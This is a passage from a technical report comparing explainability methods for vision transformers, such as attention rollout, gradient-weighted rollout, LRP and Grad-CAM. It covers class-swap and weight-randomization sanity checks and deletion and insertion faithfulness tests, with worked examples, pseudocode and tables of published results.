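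| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Raw cross-attention | 5.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| 2020 method | 7.2 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Cross-attention rules | 13.1 | 24.6 | 19.3 |

The new rules clearly outperform the other methods, but the test is lenient. It counts an outline as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5, and it excludes small objects. With a stricter threshold, the other methods were only slightly better than chance, while the new rules were two to three times better.

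The rollout baseline multiplied the last layer's cross-attention by the rollout matrices of the decoder and the encoder. The same cross-attention scored 5.6 on its own, so the multiplication destroyed nearly all of the cross-attention's information about location.

The ablations suggest that most of the improvement comes from weighting cross-attention by gradients and accumulating it over layers, and that the two self-attention factors add relatively little. Average precision fell from 13.1 to 11.7 without row normalization, and to 11.5 when the cross-attention update added only Ā, without those factors. It fell to 0.1 when each update replaced the old matrix instead of adding to it.

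LXMERT answers questions about pictures. It receives the question as text tokens and the picture as 36 regions from a separate detector, and the two sets attend to each other. Its CLS token belongs to the text, so the first row of R^tt is the map of the question and the first row of R^ti is the map of the picture. On 10,000 questions, Chefer and colleagues removed tokens from one set at a time and measured the area under the accuracy curve:

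| | Rollout | Raw attention | 2020 method | Cross-attention rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | 58.64 | 61.34 | 61.46 | 63.24 |
| Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | 57.23 | 54.17 | 52.75 | 51.10 |
| Text, least relevant first (higher is better) | 32.05 | 38.32 | 48.24 | 48.70 |
| Text, most relevant first (lower is better) | 39.29 | 32.56 | 21.68 | 21.61 |

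The gaps are small for images partly because the model can answer many questions from the text alone. Rollout's two image scores are almost equal, so its ranking of the regions was barely informative. On text, removing the words rollout ranked lowest hurt accuracy more than removing those it ranked highest, so its ranking was misleading. The new rules do best on images, where cross-attention matters most, and nearly tie with the 2020 method on text.

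In the DETR comparison, Grad-CAM used the last attention layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists at least six places where a transformer version of Grad-CAM can get its features, including cross-attention maps.

### Windows and merged patches

Multiplying the raw attention matrices directly is meaningless or impossible when a model uses windows and merged patches, as the SwinV2 example showed. The original design, from *Swin Transformer* (2021), also shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross the previous layer's window boundaries. Its attention matrices have no CLS row because the classifier averages the final tokens.

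None of this rules out a rollout product, but it takes more bookkeeping. Within a stage, a program can place each window's weights at the right positions in a full matrix that covers all the patches, with zeros between different windows. At a merge, it can insert a rectangular matrix P, in which each merged token has a weight of ¼ on each of its four patches:

$$R = M_{\text{after}}\;P\;M_{\text{before}}.$$

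The rows still sum to 1, and averaging the rows of the final matrix gives the map. The equal weights in P are another assumption, because Swin merges patches with a learned matrix that can give some patches more weight than others.

*Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) does the same with the 2021 gradient rule, averaging the rows of patches that merge. The simplest version made the dimensions match but put all the relevance in the four corners of the image, so the map was not usable.

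*Weakly Supervised Intracranial Hemorrhage Segmentation using Head-Wise Gradient-Infused Self-Attention Maps* (2023), a study of brain scans, averages each block's attention over all the receiving tokens, reverses the window shifts, and enlarges the resulting heatmaps to a common size. It then multiplies the heatmaps element by element instead of taking a matrix product. This keeps regions that are bright in every layer but loses how content moves between patches from one layer to the next. If patch a passes its content to patch b in one layer and only b gets attention in the next, a scores low even though its content was used.

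*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses rollout for a plain ViT but Grad-CAM for Swin, whose last stage still has a spatial grid. For the study's 64-pixel images, that grid is only 2 by 2, so the map can't distinguish anything smaller than a quarter of the image. Relevance propagation, as in *HiLRP*, is another option for models like Swin.

Models that merge tokens to save computation add a further difficulty: the groups depend on the image, so the program has to record them and rebuild P for each image. Equal weights would be wrong for *SWAM* (2026), which biases each merged vector toward the tokens it scores as more important. *SWAM* also uses rollout during training, as the target for the module that scores patches at the first of its three merging stages. Errors in rollout, such as excess weight on an attention sink, could affect which patches the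 trained model merges.

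## Checking that the map depends on the class and on the trained weights

A heatmap can cover the object in a picture even if the method would produce the same map for any other class, or for a network with random weights. Two tests that take little compute can detect this. A class-swap test compares the maps for two classes in the same image. A randomization test replaces trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. A map that passes both tests can still be unfaithful, but a map that fails either one is limited in what it can explain.

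### Swapping the class

The class-swap test needs an image with two objects that the model recognizes, such as a cat and a dog, and an outline of each. The user computes one map for "cat" and one for "dog", sets negative scores to zero, and divides each map by its sum. If s(c, d) is the share of class c's map that falls on object d, a simple score is

$$D=\tfrac12\big[s(\text{cat},\text{cat})-s(\text{dog},\text{cat})+s(\text{dog},\text{dog})-s(\text{cat},\text{dog})\big].$$

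Suppose the cat map puts 0.6 of its weight on the cat and 0.1 on the dog, and the dog map puts 0.3 on the cat and 0.5 on the dog. Then D is 0.35. Rollout gives the same map for both classes, perhaps with 0.5 on the cat and 0.2 on the dog, so its D is exactly 0. The same holds for flow and raw attention. Someone who looked only at rollout's cat map would see a good match and miss that the map doesn't depend on the class.

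The rank correlation between the two maps is also useful because it doesn't require outlines. It can't replace D, however, since two maps of random noise would also have a low correlation. A high correlation isn't always a fault either, because a model may rely on the same fur and ears for two breeds of dog, in which case the maps should be similar.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) uses the grid pointing game, which doesn't require drawing outlines. It builds 500 grids, each a 3 by 3 arrangement of images from different classes that the model classifies with high confidence. The score for a class is the share of positive relevance that falls in that class's cell. A class-agnostic map is the same for every class, so its nine scores sum to 1 and average 1/9, or 11%, wherever the bright spots are.

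*DAVE* (2026), which introduces a gradient-based method, uses the same game on several vision transformers. Two of them are B-cos models, whose built-in explanations scored 80% and 88%. For a ViT with 14 by 14 patches, a 2 by 2 grid is more convenient because each image then covers exactly 7 by 7 patches. The images are smaller than usual, so the user should check that the model still recognizes them.

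Most of the evidence on the methods in this report consists of example pictures. Chefer and colleagues showed maps for ImageNet images with two objects of different classes, and the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reproduces this comparison. Standard and partial LRP gave nearly the same map for both classes, although both methods start from a class score. Grad-CAM and the 2020 method gave a different map for each class.

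One likely cause is a propagation rule that keeps only positive contributions. Each backward step then multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix, and after many steps the result tends to depend less on the starting point, much as the rows of a rollout matrix become alike. Rules that keep negative contributions can avoid this.

Swapping classes can also help explain mistakes. Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, looked at six images that DeiT-Small had misclassified. In one, the correct label was "hatchet" but the model answered "Greater Swiss Mountain Dog". Their map for the model's answer highlighted the dog, and the map for the correct label highlighted the hatchet. For the other five images, switching to the correct label also moved the map to the labelled object. These examples show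 that the method responds to the class, though six chosen images can't show how often this works.

A model trained without labels has no class score to swap. For such models, *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) instead uses the similarity between the image's CLS vector and a vector that represents a concept. The user can then compare maps for two concepts.

Some studies use rollout on the grounds that each image contains only one labelled object. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) makes this argument for bird photographs, and adds a gradient-weighted map to get class information. With a single bird, rollout can suggest whether the model attends to the bird or the background. But the task is to tell 200 species apart, and rollout gives the same map for a photograph whichever species is being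 explained.

### Subtracting the evidence for rival classes

Even a class-specific map may not explain why the model preferred one class to another. In a photograph of a meal, the plate may raise the scores of both pad thai and fried rice. The maps for both dishes would then highlight the plate, even though it doesn't help the model tell the dishes apart.

A contrastive map removes this shared evidence. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-examined a version that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. If φ_t is the map for the target class t and y_s is the score of class s before the softmax, the contrastive map is

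$$\phi_t^{\text{contrast}}=\phi_t-\sum_{s\ne t}\alpha_s\phi_s, \qquad \alpha_s=\frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\ne t}e^{y_k}}.$$

The strongest rivals get the largest weights. Suppose the scores are 2 for pad thai, 2 for fried rice and 0 for ramen. With pad thai as the target, fried rice gets a weight of 0.88 and ramen 0.12:

| Region | Pad thai map | Fried rice map | Ramen map | Contrastive map for pad thai |
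|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.88 |
| Rice | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1.64 |
| Plate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The plate no longer appears in the map, and the rice now counts as evidence against pad thai. Because the weights sum to 1, a map that is the same for every class cancels completely. Rollout produces such a map, so a contrastive version of it would be zero everywhere.

For methods that are linear in the gradient, there is no need to compute a map for every class. Starting the backward pass from the softmax probability p_t gives the same result up to a scale factor:

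$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t-\sum_{s\ne t}\alpha_s\nabla y_s\Big).$$

The factor in front approaches zero when the model is confident. Taking the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_t/(1 − p_t)), instead removes this factor and leaves exactly the expression in brackets.

Gradient-weighted rollout is not linear because it clips negative products and multiplies the layers. Eriksson and colleagues removed the clipping and took gradients of the class probability. The resulting map is loosely contrastive, but it is not the weighted difference of the class maps. Two negative links can again multiply into a positive one, and the factor p_t(1 − p_t) gives short paths more weight when the model is confident.

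They tried this on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned to recognize dishes. The ordinary gradient-weighted map already highlighted noodles for pad thai and rice for the rice dish, and the contrastive version showed more detail. The two versions looked similar for an image with sushi and ramen, where one class dominated and many others had probabilities near 0.05. Grad-CAM mostly gave what they called "nonsense results" on this model. They judged all the maps by eye, so the results show that the method can work on a ViT but not how reliably.

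Eriksson and colleagues took their measurements on a convolutional network trained on bird species. They selected images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for that class. That class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with the ordinary map and to 0.76 with the contrastive one. They point out that this advantage is expected, because the contrastive map is built from the same probability that the test measures. When one class dominated, keeping the positive regions for the top class gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one.

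For a misclassified image, comparing the predicted class with only the correct class is often clearest. The gradient of the predicted class's score minus the correct class's score shows what favoured the wrong answer.

### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the standard randomization test, based on the idea that an explanation of what a model has learned should change when its learned weights are replaced with random values. Full randomization replaces all the weights at once. Cascading randomization starts with the classifier and continues layer by layer towards the input. Independent randomization replaces one layer and keeps the rest.

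```
original = relevance_map(model, image, target)
y0 = class_scores(model, image)

for part in [classifier, last_block, ..., first_block, patch_embedding]:
    reinitialize(part)                    # earlier parts stay random
    m = relevance_map(model, image, target)
    record(rank_correlation(m, original),
           top_10_percent_overlap(m, original),
           correlation(class_scores(model, image), y0))
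```

The target class has to stay the same throughout the test. The randomized model will usually predict a different class, so using its prediction as the target would mix the effect of changing the weights with the effect of changing the class.

Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a test that randomizes the data. They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. An explanation of how images relate to labels should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels. This test takes much more computation because it requires training a second model.

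They ran both tests on convolutional networks and simpler ones. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Other results depended on how they compared the maps. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomized several blocks. The rank correlation between absolute values also stayed high, but the one between signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image itself, so some of the image's structure appears in the map whatever the weights are.

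### What the test must show for rollout

Part of rollout's result follows from its definition. The map is the CLS row of M_L⋯M_1, and each matrix depends only on its own layer's attention weights. The model computes the last attention matrix from the vectors entering the last block and that block's query and key matrices. Nothing the model computes after that affects the map.

Randomizing the classifier leaves the rollout map exactly unchanged, although it reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Randomizing the last block's value and output projections, its MLP, or the final normalization also leaves the map unchanged. Raw attention and attention flow behave the same way. A gradient-weighted map normally changes when the classifier does, because its gradients pass through the classifier.

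The next step of the cascade, randomizing the last block's queries and keys, can change only M_L. Let p be the CLS row of the old M_L, q the CLS row of the new one, and R′ the product of the layers below. The two maps are then pR′ and qR′, and the Dobrushin coefficient limits how far apart they can be:

$$\tfrac12\lVert pR'-qR'\rVert_1 \le \kappa(R')\,\tfrac12\lVert p-q\rVert_1.$$

The same limit applies after several blocks if p and q are the CLS rows of the products of the randomized layers. If the lower six layers of a 12-layer model have a combined coefficient of 0.05, randomizing the upper six can move at most 5% of the weight in the CLS row. In a deep model, cascading randomization may therefore leave most of a rollout map unchanged until it reaches the lower blocks. The ranking of patches can still change if many of them have nearly equal scores.

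Full randomization gives a very different result. Many ViT implementations initialize weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. In ViT-Base, the attention scores before the softmax then have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, so most weights are within about a third of 1/197. Averaging over 12 heads evens them out further. If every weight were exactly 1/n, and U were the matrix with 1/n in every entry, then U² = U and

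$$\big(0.5I+0.5U\big)^L = 0.5^L I+(1-0.5^L)\,U.$$

In the random model's map, every patch would get the same score in the CLS row, about 0.0051 for ViT-Base. A trained model's map has more structure, so the correlation between the two would be low and rollout would pass the full randomization test. It would also pass if the trained model's classifier were random and its predictions worthless. Passing therefore shows that training shaped the attention weights, but not that the map has anything to do with the prediction.

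### Results for transformers

Direct tests of rollout are rare. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* comes closest, comparing its trained age-prediction models with randomly initialized ones. It averaged the rollout matrix over the test data and over receiving tokens, then measured the L1 distance between the resulting profile and a uniform one. The distance was about 0.018 at every depth with random weights, and between 0.13 and 0.16 after training.

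This matches the prediction of a nearly flat map for random weights. But the trained profiles were also close to flat. Their L1 distance from uniform was 0.15, so moving only 7.5% of the weight would make them uniform. The experiment used three random seeds and no images, and the paper states that the experiment doesn't establish whether the highly ranked measurements matter for the prediction.

The paper also gives a baseline for randomization tests. Rollout rankings from models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80. Two trained models with similar accuracy can therefore produce noticeably different maps, so a correlation below 1 after randomization does not by itself show that the loss of training caused the change.

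*Playing the network backward*, which uses both of Chefer and colleagues' methods as baselines, ran a cascading randomization test on ViT-B/16. Even after full randomization, the paper's own LRP-based method kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with its original maps, higher than any other method. The paper also measured the change in the routes that relevance takes through the network, which had reached the level expected for a fully random model. Much of the change in the calculation was therefore not visible in the maps.

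The same LRP-based method also produced the most stable maps when the input changed slightly. A map that never changed would be perfectly stable, so stability, though usually considered a virtue, doesn't show that a map depends on the class or the trained weights. Nishankar and colleagues similarly found rollout maps stable but poor at localization. Their benchmark covers 13 methods and five kinds of measurement, but it has no class-swap or randomization test.

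Most other tests on vision transformers come from papers that introduce a method and test only that method. Liao and colleagues randomized the linear layers in DeiT-Small's attention modules from the top down, and judged by eye that the map lost its structure. In *T-TAME*, Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2024) randomized a ViT-B/16 from its classifier down to its patch embedding and also saw a drastic change. T-TAME trains a small extra network to produce the maps, so they randomized that network separately. A change in this second test shows that the map depends on the extra network's training, but isn't evidence that it depends on the classifier's.

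*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduced a more interpretable transformer, instead measured the change by reporting absolute rank and Pearson correlations at each step of the cascade. Randomizing the linear classifier lowered the rank correlation faster than the Pearson correlation. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) ran both the weight and the label tests, but illustrated the cascade with a convolutional network.

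*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomized the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and scored the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation. For rollout, this score would depend heavily on which layers were chosen. If all ten layers came after the last attention matrix, the score would be zero.

Whether a map passes the randomization test can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) introduces a vision transformer with built-in explanations. After full randomization, the built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which alone would suggest a clear failure. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A version of gradient attention rollout also had a cosine similarity near 1, while its ranking and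 top patches changed.

Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth, non-negative maps, because both have a large average value. If two unrelated maps have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With scores that vary by 20% around their mean, this is 0.96. Rank correlation and top-patch overlap therefore suit rollout maps better, as does the unscaled range of scores, which shows whether a map has become flat.

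### Why a bigger change is not always better

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the randomization test to rank methods. In their experiments on convolutional networks, maps from Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP changed less under randomization than maps from plain gradients. But when the researchers covered image regions in the order of each map's scores, these methods were much better than gradients at identifying the regions that affected the output.

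They attribute part of this conflict to noise. A common measure of change is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C_2 is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero, so the similarity is close to zero. A program that ignored the model and drew new random dots each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage. A partial remedy is to check that a method returns the same map when run twice on the same model, but this doesn't catch noise that comes from the gradients themselves.

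Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's processing intact. The model is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomized upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a region of the image, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should give that region a score of zero both before and after randomization. When they randomized the upper layers of a VGG-16 network, faces, hats and a golf ball kept much of their relevance, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant.

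Residual connections preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing a single layer were clearly correlated, because the residual path carried information past that layer. If the output changes little, a faithful map should also change little. The same reasoning applies to a ViT, so the code above also records the correlation between the class scores to let the reader compare the change in the map with the change in the output.

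These objections don't justify rollout's result when only the classifier is random. The class scores are then meaningless, but the map is exactly the same. Because the lower layers are still trained, some similarity between the maps would be reasonable, especially in regions the model doesn't use, but the map shouldn't stay identical regardless of how the classifier uses the features.

A less disruptive version of this test keeps the trained weights but swaps two rows of the classifier, along with their biases. The network then labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, but otherwise works as before. A class-specific method's new "cat" map should match its old "dog" map, so comparing the "cat" maps from before and after the swap is equivalent to the class-swap test. Unlike a cascade, this test applies the method to a network that still works.

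## Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the input

A map can depend on the class and on the trained weights and still rank the patches' importance wrongly. Perturbation tests check the ranking against the model's behaviour, but the score depends on several choices, and conclusions about rollout often differ between papers that make different choices.

### From a ranking to a score

The tester picks a class, usually the one the model predicts, and records its probability while removing patches from most to least relevant (deletion) or restoring them in the same order (insertion). Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

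Some papers remove the least relevant patches first instead of using insertion. *READ* (2026), which runs these tests on video models, notes that the two procedures keep the same regions. Removing the bottom 30% of patches leaves the same ones visible as restoring the top 70%, so the areas under the two curves are equal if both procedures replace the hidden patches with the same content.

Suppose an image has three patches, and the model gives the predicted class these probabilities:

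| Visible patches | a, b, c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a | b | c | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A map that ranks a first, b second and c last gives these curves. The random row is the average over all six orders.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
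| Least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The two end points get half weight in the area. For the first row, the area is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05)/3 = 0.35. A map that put b before a would get 0.45, better than random but worse than this map.

Many papers report the gap between the two areas, here 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A random order has an average gap of zero, because removing a random half of the patches leaves as much information, on average, as restoring a random half. The individual areas have no fixed reference point. A deletion area of 0.35 would be worse than random if a random order gave 0.30 on the same model.

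```
order = argsort(-scores)                   # most relevant first
for k in steps from 0 to n:
    del_image = replace(image, order[:k])  # top k removed
    ins_image = replace(image, order[k:])  # only the top k visible
    deletion.append(probability(model, del_image, target))
    insertion.append(probability(model, ins_image, target))

gap = area(insertion) - area(deletion)
```

If many patches have the same score, as can happen with a high discard ratio, a sorting function may order them by position, and the test then removes them row by row from the top of the picture. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

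### What to put in place of a removed patch

A vision model expects a value at every pixel, so the tester has to put something in the removed patch's place. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this choice can decide which method wins even for a linear model. If the model multiplies pixel i, with value x_i, by a weight w_i, replacing the pixel with r_i changes the score by

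$$w_i\,(r_i - x_i).$$

Dark pixels have negative values after the usual normalization. Suppose pixel 1 has value −0.1 and weight −5, and pixel 2 has value −1 and weight −2. Setting them to zero lowers the score by 0.5 and 2 respectively, so the best map ranks pixel 2 first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 lowers the score by 2.5 and 1 on average, so the best map ranks pixel 1 first. Gradient times input is therefore an optimal method for this model when pixels are set to zero, and the plain gradient is optimal when noise is added.

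Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 methods on a convolutional network, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with the choice of replacement. It was also unstable on a ViT. The insertion ranking was more stable, but this was because insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. Methods therefore score well on insertion if they make the image recognizable in few steps. Replacements that removed information well also produced unfamiliar images, while those that kept the image familiar left some of the information in place.

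Transformers also allow the tokens themselves to be removed. *READ* compares dropping a region's tokens from the sequence with replacing the region by the average value of the video clip. Attention masking has a similar effect to dropping tokens, because it keeps a token in the sequence but prevents the others from attending to it. Neither dropping nor masking requires made-up pixel values, but the softmax spreads its weight over fewer tokens, so the input can still be unusual for the model.

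The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows that a poor replacement for the removed parts of the input can badly distort the test. They tested the class-specific methods with four replacements. Two of these, "black" and "white", were ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of the test images. The results are deletion areas, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

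| | Black | White | Lowest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored within about 0.01 of random order. The model has three classes, so a model that ignored its input would give them an average probability of one third. The black patches therefore seem to have ruined the prediction almost at once, whichever parts of the input they covered. Grad-CAM's score is nearly the same between the columns, so the problem is visible only in comparison with the random row.

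The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed input. The evidence for this is weaker for the top two methods, because their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The choice of replacement has a much larger effect on the distance from random order.

### Which output to record

The predicted class is the natural choice because the map is meant to explain what the model did. With the true class, the curve for a misclassified image can rise as the test removes the patches that misled the model. Class-specific maps computed for the true class also use information from the label, as in the earlier ImageNet tests.

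The tester can record either the class probability or whether the model's answer is still correct. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports both for a ViT-B/16. Its deletion and insertion tests measure the probability, while its "positive" and "negative" tests measure accuracy over the whole set of images. Accuracy changes only when another class overtakes the correct one. An image still counts as correct if the probability of its correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so accuracy can miss the effect of removing the first few patches.

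The later part of a deletion curve measures the model's output on images that are mostly blank. To reduce its influence, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) scores only the first 10%, 20% and 30% of removals. Poolpol and colleagues report a score for the first 30% alongside the full curve. In their results, gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM tie at 0.336 over the full range, but gradient attention rollout is slightly ahead over the first 30%, with 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117.

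Some scores correlate relevance with the effect of removal instead of using a curve. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with more total relevance cause larger drops. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, this score could not distinguish between the methods. The benchmark used only 20 sets per image, each with 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. The scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, about what you would get from correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers (1/√19, or 0.23).

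The benchmark's other measure, faithfulness estimate, removes pixels in order of relevance and correlates each drop in the model's output with the relevance removed. On ViT-B/16, rollout scored −0.120, the lowest of 13 methods, but the best method scored only 0.089. The low score is weak evidence against rollout because the differences between methods on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and that test left out rollout, which was run on only one of the eight models.

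### Images with one object and with two

Su and Luo tested rollout on a ViT-B/16 alongside the 2020 LRP-based method, AGCAM and their own BiCAM. They set the 196 patches to zero one by one, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and scored each method by the gap between the areas under the two curves. They also ran the test on VOC and COCO images that contain objects of two classes.

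| | Rollout | 2020 method | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, gap (higher is better) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| VOC, two classes, gap | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| COCO, two classes, gap | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| VOC, most relevant first (lower is better) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| VOC, least relevant first (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Rollout's gap is about 70% of BiCAM's on ImageNet, where most pictures have one main object, but only about a third on VOC. A class-agnostic map should do worse on VOC because some of the patches it ranks highest belong to the other object. The last two rows support this explanation, since rollout falls behind mostly when the test removes the most relevant patches first. It is better at finding background that is irrelevant to both classes.

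The ImageNet gaps for the three older methods match, to two decimals, those that Leem and Seo had published for AGCAM, so the independent evidence comes mainly from the results on images with two classes.

The breast MRI study approached the same question from the other side by removing the class information from the gradient methods. Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, and repeated the deletion test with attention masking:

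| | One class | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Without class information, gradient attention rollout was no better than plain rollout, and Grad-CAM was worse. In this model, the advantage of weighting rollout by gradients seems to have come entirely from knowing the class. But averaging class maps may be a poor way to use gradients, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best class-agnostic version.

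### Where rollout did well, and where it did not

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports one of the best results for rollout. A 12-layer ViT-Tiny, trained from scratch, sorted maps of silicon wafers into nine classes by their pattern of defective chips. The test changed pixels to zero, which already means "no chip" in this data, and recorded the probability of the predicted class. One of the comparison methods was RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible.

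| Ranking, same ViT-Tiny | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |

Rollout found pixels that the model needed. Combining layers also helped. Over three training runs, the deletion area averaged 0.211 for rollout and 0.367 for last-layer attention. Class-agnostic maps have little disadvantage here because each wafer has a single label and usually a single pattern.

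The comparison with Grad-CAM is less informative than it looks. The paper's example Grad-CAM map for this model is blank, possibly because the method was applied to the last encoder layer and a ViT's final patch vectors have zero gradients. A blank map can only give an arbitrary order of removal, which would explain why Grad-CAM scored so close to random.

RISE did much better than rollout, but it hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the test does. It also needed 4,000 runs of the model per image, while rollout needed one.

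Rollout's deletion area varied widely between classes, which the average does not show. It was 0.07 for defects in the centre of the wafer and 0.59 for wafers without a defect pattern. The prediction for wafers without a pattern depends on the pattern's absence, so there may be no small region whose removal would change it.

The result also depended on what replaced the removed parts of the image. With a blurred copy of the wafer instead of zeros, rollout's deletion area rose from 0.22 to 0.69, and it fell from best to second worst of the four combinations of model and method. Grad-CAM on a ResNet came first with 0.56. Blurring may leave enough of a small cluster of defects for the model to recognize. The paper gives no score for removing parts in random order with blurring, so it is unclear whether rollout still found anything useful.

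The order of the four combinations of model and method also reversed on MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, where the models only had to separate defective objects from good ones. Rollout on the ViT had the worst deletion area, 0.770, against 0.413 to 0.671 for Grad-CAM on the other three models. This doesn't show that Grad-CAM would explain the ViT better, because these are different networks, and one network's confidence may fall more slowly than another's as pixels are removed. There is no Grad-CAM or random result for the ViT on this dataset to compare with.

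Within the ViT, rollout still beat last-layer attention, which scored 0.857. RISE had a better deletion area than rollout, 0.656, but a worse insertion area, 0.792 against 0.855. All the test images showed defective objects, and blank pixels may themselves look like a defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high during deletion regardless of how the map ranked the pixels.

### The polarity test

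A token can matter a great deal because it argues against the prediction. Tests that average over many removed tokens can miss this, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check the direction of the effect for one token at a time. They take the token x* whose score e* is largest in absolute value, remove it, and compare the probability p of the predicted class before and after. The map fails on that input if

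$$e^*\,\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus x^*)\big]<0.$$

For a map with only positive scores, such as rollout, a violation means that removing the top-ranked token made the model more confident. Suppose rollout ranks "good" highest in a review that the model classifies as negative with probability 0.80. If removing the word raises that probability to 0.95, the review counts as a violation.

The test included two transformers that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: dropping it, zeroing all attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token (or a vector of zeros, for an image region).

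| Method | Share of inputs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 |
| Rollout | 0.434 |
| Last-layer attention times gradient | 0.287 |
| 2020 method | 0.265 |
| 2021 rule | 0.212 |

Rollout's top token was only slightly more likely than a random one to support the answer. The gradient-weighted methods did much better, but even the best method's top token had the wrong effect in about a fifth of cases.

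The lack of negative scores can't be the whole reason for raw attention's poor result, although Liu and colleagues attribute the result to it. The 2020 method and the 2021 rule did best, and their scores are never negative either, because both clip negative products. Integrated gradients does produce signed scores, but it had a violation rate of 0.419. A method can pass the test by discarding negative evidence, because it only has to avoid giving an opposing token the top score.

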